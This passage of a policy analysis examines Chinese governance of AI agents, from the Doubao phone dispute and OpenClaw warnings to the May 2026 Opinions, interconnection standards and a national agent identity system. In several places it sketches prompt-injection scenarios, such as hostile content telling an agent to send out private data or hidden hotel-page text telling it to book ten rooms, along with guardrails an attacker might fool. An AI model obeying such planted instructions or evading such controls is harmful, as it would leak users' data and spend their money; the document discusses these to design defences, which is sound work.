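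Several parties could have stopped the assistant. ZTE could have withheld the permission, and an e-commerce executive told Nikkei Asia that Huawei and Xiaomi, which are developing their own assistants, would never have granted it. Users could leave the assistant off. Regulators could have intervened, but Sacks's industry contacts in Beijing told her that officials were watching the phone in use before deciding what to do. In practice, the app companies had control, because an app can refuse a login without help from the phone maker or the state. With SAEP, ByteDance designed its own agent to comply with an app's refusal.

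The apps also kept their own controls. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra users reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had logged them out with warnings about the device environment. ByteDance said that the assistant had not operated any Tencent game, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If Tencent's system was reacting to the phone itself, owners could lose access to an app without using the agent in it.

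### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which can read a user's files and use their login credentials to carry out tasks. The code is open, so users in China can install it without an agreement between an AI company and a device maker, and they decide how much access to give it.

Reuters reported on 11 March 2026 that Chinese developers, leading AI companies and several local governments in technology and manufacturing hubs had promoted OpenClaw over about a month. According to Bamboo Works, crowds in Shenzhen queued outside Tencent's office for help installing it, and the governments of Shenzhen and Wuxi moved to subsidise OpenClaw projects.

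National bodies issued warnings in the same period:

- CNCERT/CC, the national cybersecurity emergency response centre, warned against uncritical use and advised authorities, state-owned enterprises and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices, according to heise's *AI bot hype in China*.
- The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database published security guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.
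- The People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued a separate warning about AI in the financial sector.

Reuters reported on 11 March, citing two people familiar with the matter, that government agencies and state firms had in recent days warned employees against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Employees who already had it were told to report it for security checks and possible removal (Hashim, 2026, *China Orders State Firms to Rip Out OpenClaw AI Over Security Fears*). Some headlines called this a ban, but The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) described a directive to refrain from installing it. The reports agree that the restriction covered work devices in the state sector, and none describes a prohibition on private use.

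Security experts called the danger a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent holds private data, connects to outside networks and reads content from strangers. An attacker who controls the content can tell the agent to send out the data. For example, *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, says that messaging apps that generate link previews can transmit sensitive data as soon as the agent writes its reply, even if the user never clicks the link. Criminals had also put fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub. ThaiCERT relays expert advice to block access to the agent's management ports from the public internet, run the agent in an isolated container and download add-ons only from trusted sources.

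This is advice about system architecture, but each user had to put it into practice, and many probably couldn't. By 12 March, people were selling uninstallation services on Chinese resale platforms, and someone who pays to have a program removed is unlikely to have configured a container for it.

Only as an employer could the state control whether OpenClaw was installed, because it decided what went onto its own machines. Elsewhere the user decided, and no company was in a position like WeChat's to block installation. An online service could still block OpenClaw from an account, but could not stop it from reading files on the user's computer.

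### Platforms as gatekeepers

Banks have the strongest security case for blocking agents like Doubao. If a bank cannot tell an agent's taps from a customer's, it cannot easily tell whether the customer authorised a transfer. Agent identifiers, which Chinese standards bodies are working on, might help, but they would not settle who is liable for a mistake. A senior security executive raised with Nikkei Asia the case of a customer who says Doubao sent money to the wrong person while acting on their instructions. Transfers and securities trades can be hard to reverse. An agent that reads the screen may also see verification codes and data belonging to other people, such as the user's contacts in a chat, who never agreed to share it with ByteDance.

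The competition case starts with advertising. Shopping apps sell advertisers places in their search results, and those places are worth less if an agent does the searching. Wan (萬) argues in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that part of the power to recommend products would move from the shopping platform to the assistant. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". In the view of Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, an app that refuses the agent is refusing its own customer. She told China Daily that an agent lawfully expresses the user's intent if it has the user's explicit authorisation and follows the rules on personal information.

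The refusals fit both explanations. Banks and telecom operators have obvious security reasons to refuse. DeepSeek and Kimi are chatbots that compete directly with Doubao, and it's harder to see why they would need the same protection as a bank. Alibaba keeps Doubao out of Taobao while its own assistant, Qwen, shops there and pays through Alipay.

UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* reports, however, that Qwen is safer than an agent that reads the screen because it works through authorised APIs and keeps a full audit log. Alipay has also opened an interface to STEPX Neo, an agent from the AI company StepFun, so it may object more to Doubao's method than to outside agents in general. Tencent's position is harder to judge, because about six weeks after Ma condemned Doubao's method, people were queuing at Tencent's office for help installing OpenClaw, which can also have very broad access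 to a computer.

Requiring every agent to use an API would remove much of the security problem, but the platform would then choose which agents get access. Relying on the user's consent alone would remove the platform's veto, but could leave a bank paying for errors it could not detect. ByteDance isn't neutral either, because it runs its own advertising and e-commerce businesses. Sacks reports a proposal to regulate agents as gatekeepers under competition law, so that Doubao could not steer shoppers to ByteDance's Douyin store.

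A more limited solution would restrict agents according to the risk of each task. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, wants standards, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would hand control back to the user before a payment or transfer. Industry insiders quoted by UDN expect food delivery, ride-hailing and ticketing to open up to agents, while WeChat contacts, Alipay payments and bank accounts allow only read-only or shallow access. This looks more workable than a single rule for all apps, because a mistaken food order costs far less than a mistaken transfer.

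### Standards on screen reading and accessibility

Before the phone appeared, the China Software Industry Association, a trade association, had issued two standards that contradict each other on this question. Its *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services* (2025), which took effect on 3 April 2025, requires "dual authorisation", in which an agent needs the consent of the third-party app and then of the user. A phone's operating system may not exploit its system permissions to take an app's data or use its functions before the app has agreed. That would rule out the way Doubao first operated.

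Under the same standard, operating systems should not switch on accessibility permission by default, and should reserve it for people with disabilities or others who need special assistance. An article on phone agents from the same month, *手机越“懂”你，隐私越透明？* (2025), quotes a computer scientist who compares the permission to a master key card. A study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, which Sacks describes, examined six phones and found that agents used the permission to read whole screens and operate apps without notifying users. Some phones switched it off after finishing a task, but others left it on after hailing a ride. The standard's restriction is inconsistent with another of its clauses, which allows agents to use the accessibility service if their privacy policy declares the purpose.

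In October 2025 the association published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*, under which third-party apps should not demand authorisation beyond the user's. In return, agents should not make payments, trade shares, change passwords, sign agreements, permanently delete data or unlock doors for a user. Before less serious actions, such as sending a message or placing an unpaid order, the agent must show a reminder and let the user stop it. It must also log its actions for the user to review. Three of the named drafters worked on both standards, but the later one does not mention the earlier one.

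Both documents are group standards, which industry associations issue and companies may adopt or ignore. They have no legal force of their own and rank below the national standards described earlier. WeChat could cite the April text to defend its block, and ByteDance could cite the October text to complain about it.

On the day the phone went on sale, another industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, issued guidelines that favoured the apps. The guidelines forbid agents to bypass an app's verification by imitating a user, though the committee acknowledges that a robust system of dual authorisation will take time to build. In early 2026, a US federal judge took a similar position in a preliminary injunction ordering the company Perplexity to keep its browser agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts.

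ByteDance's SAEP falls between the October standard and dual authorisation. It honours an app's refusal, which the standard would not require, but treats silence as consent, which dual authorisation would not allow. ByteDance can also change SAEP because it is the company's own protocol. The government's May 2026 policy on agents addressed user authorisation in general terms.

Rules for payments have gone further. A financial technology alliance published recommendations on agents in response to the Doubao dispute. On 24 August 2026, China's state-backed payment association issued the country's first industry guidelines for payments by agents, including a "know your agent" mechanism, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers 'Know Your Agent' Rules for AI Payments* (2026). The guidelines are only a convention, but the association released them under the guidance of the People's Bank of China,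 which gives payment companies a stronger reason to follow them than to follow either software standard.

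## The May 2026 policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, five months after the Doubao phone went on sale, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. It was China's first policy framework devoted to agents. Ten of its 38 items concern safety. Another 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from pest diagnosis on farms to drafting legal documents for courts, and the rest cover technology, standards and the industry.

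The emphasis on use follows from the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" policy, which set a goal of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The Cyberspace Administration of China called the Opinions a concrete measure for carrying out that policy. Beijing also treats agent companies as strategically important. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy.

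### Which systems count as agents

The Opinions define an agent by the five autonomous abilities listed earlier, from perception to execution. The CAC's question-and-answer note gives as examples phone assistants, software that manages a personal device, and cloud agents. The Opinions also cover agents with physical bodies, such as robots that clean, work in warehouses, help care for the elderly or handle hazardous materials.

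*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2026), an assessment for the World Internet Conference, defines an agent partly by how little people intervene in its work. The Chinese definition has no such test, so it is unclear whether some simple software counts as an agent. A program that watches one air route and buys a ticket when the fare falls below a set price can perceive, remember and act, but comparing two numbers may not count as decision-making. This ambiguity matters little for now, because the Opinions attach no duties to being an agent, but a regulator who copied the wording into a binding rule would have to resolve it.

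### Three classes of decision

Item 6 is the part of the Opinions closest to architecture-level control. In the Geopolitechs translation, it calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision, and for clarity about the permissions they require:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make on its own

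Users keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and have the final say over it, and the agent may not exceed their authorisation. The item is two sentences long and does not assign any specific act to a class. Geopolitechs lists questions this leaves open for product designers, such as whether an agent may delete files, email customers or submit a government form.

For example, someone in Wuhan might ask an AI agent to arrange a weekend in Chengdu. The Opinions don't list assignments to the classes, so those below only illustrate what the classes could mean in practice.

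| Act | Illustrative class | Reason | Control in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights and hotels | Left to the agent | A mistake changes nothing | Read-only access to travel sites |
| Hold a room that the traveller can cancel free of charge | Left to the agent | The traveller can undo it before the deadline | Limit on the number of holds; immediate notice |
| Book a flight and send the airline an ID number | Needs authorisation | Creates a contract and discloses personal data | Confirmation showing airline, date and fare |
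| Pay | Needs authorisation | Money can be hard to recover | Spending cap; confirmation in the payment app |
| Cancel a booking without a fee | Needs authorisation | The seat or room may sell to someone else | Confirmation with a warning about availability |
| Cancel at a loss, or accept a voucher instead of a refund | Reserved to the user | The traveller gives up money or a legal claim | Agent prepares the page; traveller completes it |
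| Raise the spending cap or change the payment password | Reserved to the user | The agent would be widening its own authority | No permission to change these settings |

On a holiday weekend, an agent that cancels too readily can do more damage than one that books too readily, because the traveller may not be able to get the same seat back. So cancelling may not be the safest act on the list after searching, even though it undoes an earlier step.

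Payment is the hardest act to classify. The software association's October 2025 standard would bar agents from making payments, and ByteDance promised the same restriction for the first Doubao phone. The payment association's August 2026 guidelines assume that agents will pay. The Opinions are closer to the second view, because item 22 encourages agents to improve online shopping and bill payment. The class could also depend on the amount, since a traveller might let an agent buy a metro ticket without asking, but not a flight.

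In item 6's third class, the agent acts on its own, so the user can keep the final say only by setting limits beforehand, stopping the agent while it works or reversing the act afterwards. A user can reverse a free hold on a hotel room until the cancellation deadline, but loses the final say over a non-refundable ticket as soon as the agent pays, unless the user approved the purchase or set limits that covered it. The sensible reading is therefore that acts a user can't reverse belong in the first two classes, though the Opinions do not say so. The right to know also depends on timing, since a notice that arrives after the cancellation deadline is of little use.

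### Guardrails, records and recovery

The classes would have little effect if an agent could ignore them, so item 7 calls for technologies such as embedded rules and behavioural guardrails, though the Opinions define neither term. In the travel example, an embedded rule could be a few lines of code that refuse any payment above 2,000 yuan, whatever the model requests. A guardrail could be a second program that checks each proposed act and blocks those that look unlawful or unusual for the agent. The fixed rule is easier to verify but covers only the cases its author anticipated. The second program covers more cases, but an attacker may be able to fool it, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns of a similar weakness in organisations where many agents share one foundation model, and recommends authorisation and monitoring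 for each instance.

The same item proposes exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in "key application scenarios". A blockchain is a record shared by several parties, none of whom can change an old entry without the others noticing. It could help resolve a dispute between the traveller and the agent's developer over whether the traveller had approved a hotel, though it could not prove that the entry was accurate when the agent wrote it. It's unclear whether a weekend trip would count as a key scenario.

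Item 2 covers tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text that tells the agent to book ten rooms:

1. Monitoring software detects that ten rooms is odd for one traveller.
2. The system intervenes by pausing the task and asking the traveller.
3. If the agent carries on, the payment service blocks the charge.
4. The system recovers by cancelling any rooms already booked and undoing other changes.

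The developer can build the first two steps, but blocking is more reliable at the bank or payment app, which a compromised agent does not control. Recovery depends on the hotel's cancellation terms, so the developer cannot guarantee it. To prevent systemic risks, Item 10 adds joint review by people and machines, with the ability to intercept an agent's acts. The Opinions don't define "systemic", but one example might be thousands of AI travel agents rebooking at once after an airport closes.

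Item 9 covers the parts that developers get from others, including models, APIs and add-on tools, and proposes a shared warning system for flaws in them. China's national vulnerability database had already recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw from 14 to 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. The national computer virus centre also found many fake OpenClaw add-ons that contained Trojans.

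The other items are worded as loosely as item 2, with verbs such as "explore" and "strengthen", and none requires a company to install anything by a certain date. In its note, the CAC describes the work on permissions and behavioural control as guidance for product research and development.

### Tiers by use

Item 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have, not by the size or ability of the underlying model. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to allow, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the controls under the Opinions are company self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

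Filing and testing would extend the procedure public chatbots already go through. Recall is newer for AI software, and the Opinions do not explain it. Carmakers recall cars to repair or replace a part, but recalling an agent might mean updating it, suspending it or removing certain permissions. The maker could do any of these remotely for a cloud service, but not for an open-source agent on a user's own computer.

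The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security to face the strictest requirements. Item 3 is consistent with this, since it supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. The 19 uses that the government wants to promote also cover most of these sectors. It wants hospitals to use agents to help diagnose disease, grid operators to use them to dispatch power, and government offices to use them to help approve applications. Officials therefore have to promote agents in the sectors where they are supposed to be most careful with them.

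The travel agent is hard to place in either tier. Arranging a weekend away seems closer to entertainment than to banking, but the agent also moves money and handles identity documents. Regulators could treat the whole product as low-risk and rely on the payment company to control transfers, or they could apply the stricter tier only to its payment function. The second option would suit general-purpose assistants better, since the same product may book hotels and interpret medical reports. Item 11 refers to application scenarios, which would allow this approach.

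The Opinions also do not connect the tiers to the three classes of decision. A hospital agent in the strict tier might make many small decisions alone, while a shopping agent in the lenient tier might ask its user about every purchase. A developer would not know which permissions to grant until regulators had set both the tier and the class.

### Legal force

The CAC issued the Opinions on 8 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Some commentators treat them as a law that took effect on 15 July 2026, and Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI* gives that date. However, that is when the measures on human-like AI services took effect.

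In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao presents rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments that China introduced in July 2026. Readers of such a summary could easily assume that all three took effect together.

The Opinions contain no effective date or penalty clause. On 14 May, Xinhua called them "guidelines" and described the measures on human-like services as "regulations" that mandate security assessments and filings. The closest thing to a sanction is item 14, under which industry organisations would run a voluntary credit-rating scheme. It provides for "lawful disciplinary actions" over abuse of technology, induced consumption, false advertising and concealed defects, but any punishment would need a basis in another law.

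Global Law Experts writes that the Opinions require agent technology to meet strict security baselines. This matches the language, which calls safety a bottom-line requirement, but a company that ignored it would break no rule in the document itself. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, whose comments China Policy summarises, describes the Opinions in weaker terms, as a supporting document for the "AI+" policy. In his view, they give governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms rules for pilots, testing and rollout.

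Wang's account explains how a document without penalties could still affect companies. A public hospital that buys an AI agent could write the three classes of decision into the contract, and the supplier would have to comply. A start-up that sells an AI travel agent directly to consumers has no customer that would impose such terms.

Existing laws apply to AI agents. Reed Smith warns multinational companies that deploying agents in China may expose them to risks under current law. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, requires separate consent for sensitive data, including financial accounts and a person's movements. An AI agent that books travel handles both, so its developer already has to ask users for separate consent, whether or not the Opinions are binding.

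No binding rule on agents in general appears to have been issued since the policy, as of early December 2026, and most of the follow-up documents have been voluntary. In July, the China Internet Association released a self-regulatory pact on agents and personal information, which Baidu and other companies signed, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The August payment guidelines and the November convention were also voluntary, and the mandatory agent standard was still being drafted when The Tribune reported on it in September.

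Binding rules seem more likely to arrive sector by sector. Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, mentions new rules on AI in finance, which could cover agents inside banks. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), from late October, attributes the year's tougher enforcement to content labelling and new sector-specific rules. Wang expects "small-incision" legislation, narrow laws that each address a typical risk. Legal 500 describes this as China's usual approach to AI, so China may never pass one comprehensive law on agents.

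### Many approvals and unforeseen acts

If regulators did make item 6 binding, the travel agent would have to ask for authorisation whenever the table above requires it. A weekend in Chengdu might involve seven purchases: two flights, a hotel, a train from the airport, insurance, a museum ticket and a restaurant deposit. For each one, the agent would ask once to share personal details and once to pay, making 14 prompts in total. Many people would soon start pressing "yes" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

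If the traveller reads one request in five and recognises nine in ten of the bad requests they read, they will stop only 18 percent of all bad requests. These figures are invented, but any low reading rate has a similar result. The log would still record a valid approval for each payment, and the developer could point to it in a dispute. Extra prompts can therefore shift responsibility to the user without giving them more control.

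Developers can reduce the number of prompts by grouping them. The traveller could approve the whole itinerary on one screen, or authorise any direct flight on Friday under 1,500 yuan. Either approach makes careful reading more likely, but also gives the agent more room to choose. A broad authorisation such as "arrange my trip" moves most acts from the second class to the third, even if the developer documents them as authorised by the user. Bamboo Works raises the same problem when it asks what counts as meaningful consent if apps bundle permissions.

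The source of the confirmation message also matters. If the model writes it, a hostile web page that has misled the model may also have corrupted the message, so that the traveller approves a payment to a hotel and the money goes to someone else. The payment app would be a better source, because it can show the actual payee and amount. Yocco (2026), a user experience researcher, argues in *Designing For Agentic AI* that trustworthiness comes from a design process, while autonomy comes from a technical system. To make approval meaningful, a regulator would probably have to set requirements for that process, such as where the confirmation text comes from and how often the system may ask for approval. The Opinions don't address this.

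Item 6 also covers only the user, who is not always the person affected. When a government office uses an agent to help decide applications, as item 29 envisages, the user is the official. The official keeps the final say under item 6, but the applicant gains no right to know that the office used an agent.

Acts that nobody foresaw are harder still. For example, an airline might cancel a flight to Chengdu at two in the morning and offer a seat via another city if the traveller accepts within 15 minutes. The traveller is asleep and authorised only a direct flight. The agent would exceed its authorisation by accepting, but the traveller would lose the seat if it waited.

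The Opinions do not specify who decides which class such an act belongs to. Regulators decide which scenarios are permitted in sensitive sectors, but a scenario is much broader than a single airline offer. Elsewhere, item 13 leaves platforms and service providers to write the rules and user agreements that set out each side's rights and responsibilities. In practice, the developer would choose a default when building the agent, and the model would classify each new event. A model that misunderstands the airline's offer may also misclassify it.

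The simplest default is to refer every unlisted act to the user. This is safe, but it adds prompts and does not help a traveller who is asleep. A better default would use fixed code outside the model to check a few properties of every act, including acts nobody foresaw. The code could check whether the act costs more than a set amount, can be undone by the user, discloses personal data or changes a contract. Taking the replacement seat changes a contract, so the agent would have to wake the traveller or follow an instruction they had left in advance.

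Developers would still choose the thresholds, and a company that earns commission on bookings has a reason to set them high. The World Economic Forum identifies another difficulty, keeping limits on an agent's authority in force as the system changes. A model update could alter how the agent classifies actions without anyone changing the rules, so a test it passed at launch would be weak evidence a year later.

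### How other countries compare

Few countries have settled these questions. Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, four months before the Chinese policy. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one, which starts from 19 priority uses. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an initiative on standards for agents.

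Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh provide the broadest comparison. In November 2026 they published an assessment of 24 countries, including China, against 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Each country received a tier from S, the highest, to D on each indicator, and the assessment counts S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The following results bear most closely on control of agents:

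| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | Main conditions for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | 16 | National standards and membership of the international AI standards committee |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 | A public register, and audits or inspections since 2024 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an incident |
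| Risk mitigation, permission limits and control of deployment | 5 | Arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system, and actual use of them |
| Agent permissions, responsibility and traceability | About one-third | An official document on agents, requirements on permissions or oversight, and regulatory action |

The figure of five countries is better evidence of regulators' willingness to intervene than of how many countries limit what AI systems can access. Under the conditions in the appendix, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024 to reach tier A. Only tier S requires published information about permissions.

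The indicator on agents is closer to the subject, but its standard is low. Official guidance is enough to meet the conditions on permissions and human oversight, and a risk advisory about a specific product counts as regulatory action. A country could therefore reach the top tier without a binding rule on agents. China's Opinions, together with the official warnings about OpenClaw, would probably qualify for tier A. About two-thirds of the countries did not reach this level.

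The assessment gives no scores or rankings for individual countries, so readers cannot check how it treated China. This matters because the writing group came entirely from Chinese universities, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the World Internet Conference, which began in 2014 as an event organised by the CAC and Zhejiang province. The group worked under Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge.

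The wider list of members and contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the three state telecom operators and CAICT, along with foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI. It also includes Tencent and ZTE, which were on opposite sides of the Doubao dispute. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in how governments regulate agents. The assessment states that it represents no individual, institution or country, and it publishes its criteria in detail, so readers can find weaknesses like those above.

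Its recommendations are more specific than the Opinions on several points, including human confirmation of high-impact operations, conditions under which an agent must stop, and the ability to undo its actions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want responsibility to fall on whoever actually controls the models, interfaces, permissions and the setting in which people use the agent. The developer of the travel agent would then be responsible for the default that accepted the airline's offer, and the payment company for a charge above the cap.

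## Agent identity and connection standards

So far the traveller's agent has dealt with websites and payment apps made for people. If the hotel in Chengdu also uses an agent, the traveller's agent needs information that a human customer would get from a sign or a web page. It needs an identifier for the hotel's agent, to tell it from an impostor, and a description of what that agent can do, since an agent that quotes prices may not be authorized to give refunds. Both agents also need a protocol, a shared set of rules for the form and order of messages.

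Ordinary accounts and passwords are poorly suited to identifying agents, because each belongs to one service. Chang (2026), the founder of a Chinese open-source agent protocol, argues in the presentation *AWiki* that agents need an identity that is separate from any particular business and works without a person present. A shared protocol also saves work. Ten agents that each use twenty tools could need 200 separate connectors, but only 30 implementations if every agent and tool follows the same protocol.

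The May 2026 policy told officials to explore registration platforms for agents. Wilcox's *Beijing Published the Blueprint for a National AI Agent Operating System* describes the industry ministry's Document No. 121, signed on 3 June, which sets out 17 tasks for 2026–2028. The document calls for an "Internet of Agents" (智能体互联网), in which agents connect directly to one another through a common protocol and run largely on cloud services.

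### The seven parts of GB/Z 185-2026

The technical basis is a series of seven national documents, GB/Z 185-2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Agent Interconnection*. The standards authorities first presented it on 22 May 2026, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, and held a press conference about it on 26 June. The China Electronics Standardization Institute coordinated the drafting by more than 70 organisations. The table follows the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026), an official explanation of the series, and the last column applies each part to the hotel.

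| Part | Subject | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | The components of the network and their roles | The hotel, the registry and the booking database each have a place |
| 2 | Identity code | How to encode, assign and manage codes | The hotel's agent has a code that no other agent has |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | The hotel's agent proves that the code is its own |
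| 4 | Agent description | How to describe an agent's abilities, and register, publish and update the description | "Quotes prices and takes bookings" |
| 5 | Agent discovery | How one agent finds another | The traveller's agent looks for hotels in Chengdu |
| 6 | Agent interaction | One-to-one, group and mixed exchanges | The two agents agree on a room, and an airline's agent joins them |
| 7 | Tool invocation | Architecture, steps and data formats for calling outside tools | The hotel's agent checks the booking database |

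Parts 2 and 3 matter most for control. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, allocates its code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke them. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, and what each may access depends on its credentials and the result of that check.

A provider that suspended the hotel's agent would therefore cut it off from every agent that follows the standard, even though the software would still run. How much power registration gives the state depends on who the providers are, and the ministry's explanation does not identify them. It also does not describe any test of whether an agent has the abilities it publishes, so a code would show the traveller which agent made an offer but not whether the offer was good.

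The series is only guidance, as its GB/Z prefix indicates. According to the Securities Times report *智能体互联"国标"发布* (2026), Zhu Meina, deputy head of the standards technology department at the State Administration for Market Regulation, said this format would accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error. She also said the authorities would make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European standards bodies, says the change will follow trials with pilot organisations, and that all agents operating in China may then need a Chinese-standard identifier. Neither source gives a date.

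More than 50 companies were piloting the series by late June, and *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture* (Ma, 2026) names Beijing's Haidian district as the first pilot zone. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reported that, at a conference in July, organisers issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. That figure doesn't show whether any agent has used its code to deal with another company's agent.

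### How the series compares with MCP and A2A

Two protocols from American companies already serve many of the same functions. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent ask another to do a job, follow its progress and receive the result. Each A2A agent publishes an "Agent Card" describing its abilities, but it can keep its internal plans and tools private. Part 7 of the Chinese series therefore corresponds roughly to MCP, and Parts 4 to 6 to A2A.

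The ministry says that these protocols have produced no unified consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, see more convergence, since a neutral industry foundation now oversees the protocols and has brought an earlier rival into A2A. Seven of the eight authors work at Microsoft, which takes part in that effort. But they concede that it is easy to standardise how tools are presented and much harder to standardise trust. MCP servers written by volunteers vary in quality, permission models are inconsistent, and nobody has settled how to validate Agent Cards at scale.

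The Chinese series of standards adds an issuer that assigns codes and can withdraw them. Companies using MCP or A2A can choose to get identity from other products. The Chinese approach gives agents from unrelated companies a common way to check each other, but it also creates a central point that can fail or exclude people.

### The national identity layer

An identity code shows which agent acted, but not who is responsible for it. A separate state system is meant to link the agent to that person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026) describes this national system, which ties an agent to a verified person without telling the businesses it deals with who that person is. The first author, He, runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it, and his co-authors work for state bodies involved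 in the system. Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system, so the following description rests on the paper's account.

Three bodies have the main roles. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which oversees the police, runs the national online identity service. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the NDRC, records which agents belong to whom, using a number in place of a name. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, assigns agents their addresses.

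A person links an agent in six steps:

1. The person opens SIC's application, which sends them to the MPS service. The service verifies their identity, including a check of their face.
2. The service tells SIC that the person is real and sends a "pairwise reference", a number that stands for this person in dealings with SIC only. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person.
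3. SIC issues the person a decentralised identifier (DID), a type of digital identifier that the web standards body W3C has standardised.
4. The person installs a connector from SIC next to the agent. The agent has a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, which the person registers with SIC.
5. SIC issues a credential, a signed digital certificate that ties the public key to the person's DID. It contains neither the name nor the pairwise reference.
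6. CNNIC issues an address that looks like an email address and leads to the agent's current location and public key.

The first three steps happen once per person and the rest once per agent. For a company, the system checks the national register of organisations instead of a person's face.

He and colleagues call this arrangement "split-knowledge binding", because no single body holds the whole chain:

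| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| MPS identity service | Which person a pairwise reference stands for | Which agents that person has |
| SIC | Which agents belong to a pairwise reference | The person's name |
| CNNIC | An agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| A business the agent calls | Which agent called, and when | The person's name and the pairwise reference |

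Only the pairwise reference can join the first two rows. The MPS service already returned anonymous results of this kind to other organisations, so SIC built on an existing design. The legal basis is the Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service, in force since 15 July 2025, which define an online number made of letters and digits that contains no readable personal information.

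### Tracing a fraud to a person

Suppose a fraudster links an agent to his own identity and uses it to offer cheap hotel rooms on a booking platform. A traveller's agent then pays 800 yuan for a room that does not exist.

1. To list the room, the swindler's agent calls the platform's gateway, the software that checks incoming requests. The gateway asks for proof of a verified owner, and the connector generates a fresh proof from the credential for this one call.
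2. The gateway checks the proof and keeps a record of it. The agent also signs its offer with its private key, and the traveller's agent stores the signed copy.
3. The traveller arrives in Chengdu and finds no room. Neither the traveller nor the platform can look up the seller's name, so the traveller goes to the police.
4. Investigators test the signature against the public key. A match proves that this agent made this offer, and the platform's record supports it.
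5. With a valid legal order, the investigators require SIC to hand over the pairwise reference for the agent. SIC does not learn the name behind it.
6. With another order, they require the MPS service to say whom the reference stands for. The service does not learn which agent is involved.
7. The investigators combine the two answers and have a name.

Investigators cannot always trace an action to the agent responsible. Gateways may accept calls without proof of identity, which leaves the platform without a signed record. Helper agents that share the connector of the agent that created them also share its keys, so the signature identifies the group but not the helper that made the offer. If an agent does harm without signing anything or calling a gateway that keeps records, investigators need other evidence.

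The chain can also work as designed and still lead to the wrong person. The swindler could pay a student to pass the face check and then link any number of agents to the student's identity. Other real-name systems have led to markets in verified accounts, so He and colleagues expect this kind of fraud. Checking each person only once makes it cheaper.

In this example, the police might not need the system. The 800 yuan went to an account, and payment companies have to verify their customers' identities, so the police could often identify the recipient from the payment. The identity layer should help more when there is no payment to trace, such as when an agent makes hundreds of false bookings to stop a competitor's guests from getting rooms.

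### An institutional separation

The mathematics does not stop the two agencies from combining what they know. Their separation depends on their mandates and the law, and He and colleagues say that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. No technical control could block an order that is formally valid but improper.

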